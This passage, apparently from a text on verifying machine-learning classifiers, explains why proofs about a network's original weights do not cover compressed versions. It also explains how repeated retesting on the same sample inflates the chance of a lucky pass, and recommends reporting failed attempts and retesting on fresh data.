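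Compressing a network stores its weights less precisely. Wurm points out that a proof treats the weights as constants, so a proof for the original network doesn't cover the compressed one, or one with a memory fault. Proving a property for every small error in the weights is a different and harder problem, and the usual solvers can't handle it just by adding the weights as unknowns.

Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a classifier's true flip rate is exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers retrain it five times without lowering that rate and test each version on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Reusing the same 5,000 applications is worse, because developers gradually adapt the classifier to that sample. Developers should therefore state in the final report how many versions failed before one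 passed, and test the passing version once more on applications that nobody has used before.
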